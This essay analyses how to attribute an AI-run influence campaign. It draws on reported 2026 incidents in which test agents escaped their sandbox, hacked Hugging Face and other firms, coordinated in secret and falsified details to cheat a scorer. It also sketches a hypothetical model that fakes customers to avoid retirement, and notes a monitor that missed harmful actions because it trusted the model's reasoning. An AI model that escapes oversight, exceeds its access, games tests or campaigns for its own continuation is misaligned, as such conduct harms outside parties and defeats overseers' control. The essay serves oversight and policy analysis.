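Investigators usually need contracts, invoices or internal documents to distinguish a government from a contractor. Leaked files, for example, connected the Politology network to Russian intelligence. To show that an AI acted on its own behalf, investigators have to rule out both, and no single piece of evidence is likely to be enough.

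Suppose investigators start by estimating a 1 percent chance that a campaign serves an AI's own aims. The posts don't change the estimate, because they would look the same if a human sponsor were behind them. A thorough search then finds no sponsor. Human sponsors often hide successfully, so that result might be only three times as likely if the AI acted for itself, which would raise the estimate to about 3 percent. Logs showing that the model planned the campaign unasked might be 50 times as likely if the aims were its own, which would raise the estimate to 60 percent. If the model did the same in controlled tests, and that result were ten times as likely if the aims were its own, the estimate would reach 94 percent.

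These numbers are illustrative, and they are calculated as if each piece of evidence were independent of the others, which could be wrong. If someone had secretly trained the model to promote itself, it would plan the campaign without being asked and do so again in every test, even though the aim originally came from that person.

Cases that mix human instructions with the AI's own initiative would be even harder to judge. A devoted customer might ask the old model to help save it, and the model might then invent 300 more customers without being asked. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a software maintainer, had instructions not to stand down but apparently no order to attack anyone. People who wanted to play down such a case could cite the human's instructions, while those who were worried could cite what the AI did beyond them.

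### A break-in by AI agents

A series of cyber incidents in 2026 shows how attribution works when the evidence is unusually good. In July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure whether GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could find and exploit flaws in software. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but according to OpenAI's technical report, they got online on July 8 through flaws in a server that supplied them with software packages. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

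Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish. The company had more than 17,000 logged events but did not know which model was responsible. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both explanations imply a human attacker. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

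On July 17, OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about suspicious activity inside OpenAI led its staff to an outside account where the agents had been storing files, including Hugging Face passwords and access keys. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these after the attack, and its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's server. OpenAI announced the connection on July 21.

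OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem several times, beginning much earlier, but no one had recognised them as a warning. In May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, staff investigated an alert, traced it to the test and decided they didn't need to stop it. On July 5, they found that agents had taken over the package server, so they shut it down, fixed some flaws and resumed testing two days later. The people responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the messages mattered.

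Even with extensive logs, the agents' motives were open to interpretation. OpenAI explained the break-in as an attempt to cheat on the test by finding solutions online. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, agreed that the agents wanted to cheat, but concluded that they had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer, and less to steal answers.

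The three investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, estimated that 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some agents acted as recruiters, pressing others to run experiments that would help the group but probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified small details to try to deceive the scorer. An AI with a reason to hide an influence campaign might also falsify the records that investigators need most.

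### Working out why Claude attacked real systems

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, and then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding any others as serious.

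In all four cases, the model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key from one of them to enter a security company's database.

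Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that reading and said it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from different points in the transcript and changed the evidence it was given. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

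They also simulated the situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly to complete their tasks. It found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to evade oversight.

Investigators could test the old model in a similar way. They could tell some copies that retirement was imminent, give them internet access and social media accounts, and see whether they started a campaign. Other copies would get the same tools but no news of retirement. If only the copies facing retirement campaigned, that would be strong evidence that the model's aim was to stay in use. But if the model recognised the test, it might behave differently from how it did in the real campaign. The newer Claude models took harmful actions only after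 stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

### How companies and officials reacted

OpenAI stopped the test, locked away the research model and ended all work with it on July 25. Anthropic described its own changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents.

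In early August, fifteen state attorneys general (2026) accused OpenAI of "unprecedented and alarming misconduct" and told it to preserve its records. They also asked it to protect whistleblowers and to stop the tests until it could run them safely, according to the Iowa Attorney General (2026), who led the group. According to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, the attorneys general cited reports that an agent had left instructions for future versions of itself on how to escape. The leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. On August 24, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena.

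California sued OpenAI on November 16. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told state officials it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give them full details, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). California wants financial penalties and a court order against unfair business practices. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

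This was a much stronger reaction than exposed influence operations usually get. It came within weeks, and officials blamed the company that built the AI. But they mostly used consumer-protection and business law to seek better conduct from that one company, and their demands would not slow AI development in general.

The backlash was mixed in other ways too. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported new calls for limits on the technology. But OpenAI argued, on the day it admitted responsibility, that models with hacking skills could help defenders find weaknesses first. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, calling for "broad access to AI for every defender". Companies could respond to an exposed influence campaign in the same way, by selling more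 AI to detect AI-written persuasion.

### Whether the incidents counted as warning shots

Many commentators said people should treat the incidents as a warning shot. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, written in August, agrees that they got serious attention but points out that earlier signs had not. In November 2025, Anthropic revealed that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several attacks. The story made front pages, but Washington soon moved on. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed deep inside a 244-page document that a Claude model had escaped its test environment and posted on public websites. An attacker who used AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies got even less attention.

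The essay suggests that the July incidents may have had more impact partly because the AI companies themselves told the public that the incidents mattered. They also made a good story. If that is right, people are more likely to notice a warning when someone with authority presents it clearly. In the old model's case, the company would probably have to do this, and it would have both the best evidence and the most to lose by publishing it. A company might still do so voluntarily, since Anthropic searched for incidents and disclosed what it found. California's lawsuit could make companies more open by punishing secrecy, or it could make their lawyers more cautious about what they admit.

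### Why an opinion campaign would be harder to recognise

The intruder at Hugging Face clearly had no permission to enter its systems, and the company had good reason to report the break-in. The old model's fake accounts would break platform rules, but they would post opinions that real customers hold and are free to express. The people the model persuaded might not feel like victims.

The records would also be harder to match. If two companies find the same stolen access keys, they have almost certainly found the same attacker, but an opinion that both companies find may come from unrelated people who share it. A platform could do better by sending the exact text of suspicious posts to AI companies, which could search their logs for it. A match would identify the model and perhaps the conversation in which it planned the post. But someone would first have to suspect the posts, and the search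 would fail if the model had handed the campaign to an open-weight system on unmonitored hardware.

Finally, the harm would be uncertain. OpenAI could list the servers its agents had entered, but nobody could say how many customers would have wanted to keep the old model even without the campaign. The company could therefore describe the campaign as spam that had changed nothing.

### Reasons to expect a stronger response

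Proof that a company's model had secretly campaigned against its overseers would still be new. In the 2026 incidents, the agents were trying to complete or cheat on tasks that people had set them, so it was reasonable to treat the incidents partly as failures of testing. A model that campaigned unasked would have an aim beyond its task. Anthropic looked for such an aim in its own incidents and did not find one. Officials reacted strongly to agents that were trying to pass a test. They might be at least as alarmed by a model that had deceived its company to avoid retirement, and the story would be easy to explain to voters.

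The response would also depend less on how dramatic the case was if officials had decided in advance which signs required action. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, proposed a framework for doing this. It borrows "indications and warning" from intelligence work, in which analysts watch for specified signs that a threat is developing. IST's *Q&A* (2026) describes five levels of severity for a loss of control over AI, with signs that may appear first in research settings, then in products and eventually across whole systems. The framework aims to turn a vague risk into "immediately actionable governance signals".

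Levels 3 and 4 differ mainly in whether people can still reverse the situation. At Level 3, several signs may appear together, but people can intervene. At Level 4, people may be losing that ability, and the AI may be actively concealing what it does. The old model's campaign would be hard to place, because months of concealment suggest Level 4, but the company could still switch the model off, which suggests Level 3. Either rating would require more than deleting the accounts.

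Such a framework could especially help with slow events. IST worries most that people will lose control so gradually that they don't notice, and a list of signs can trigger a review even when no single event is shocking. The framework can't solve the attribution problem, because officials who believe that a rival company ran the campaign will not record it as a loss of control.

### When the campaign's audience has to judge it

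The old model's campaign would target its company's managers and customers, and the journalists who cover the company. After the exposure, many of the same people would help decide how seriously to take it. A manager who had argued for keeping the model would have to admit that fake customers had helped persuade them. Real customers might say the campaign had only expressed what they already thought, and some would defend the model.

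Time would help a little, since most of the effect of a persuasive conversation fades within months. But if the managers had already cancelled the retirement, that decision would stand until someone persuaded them to reverse it, possibly against the wishes of customers the campaign had won over.

Automated reviewers can be misled too. When Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems would have caught the Mythos 5 incident, the system flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 percent. A company investigating the old model could likewise show some reviewers only what the model did, without its explanations. It could also choose reviewers whom the campaign had never reached.
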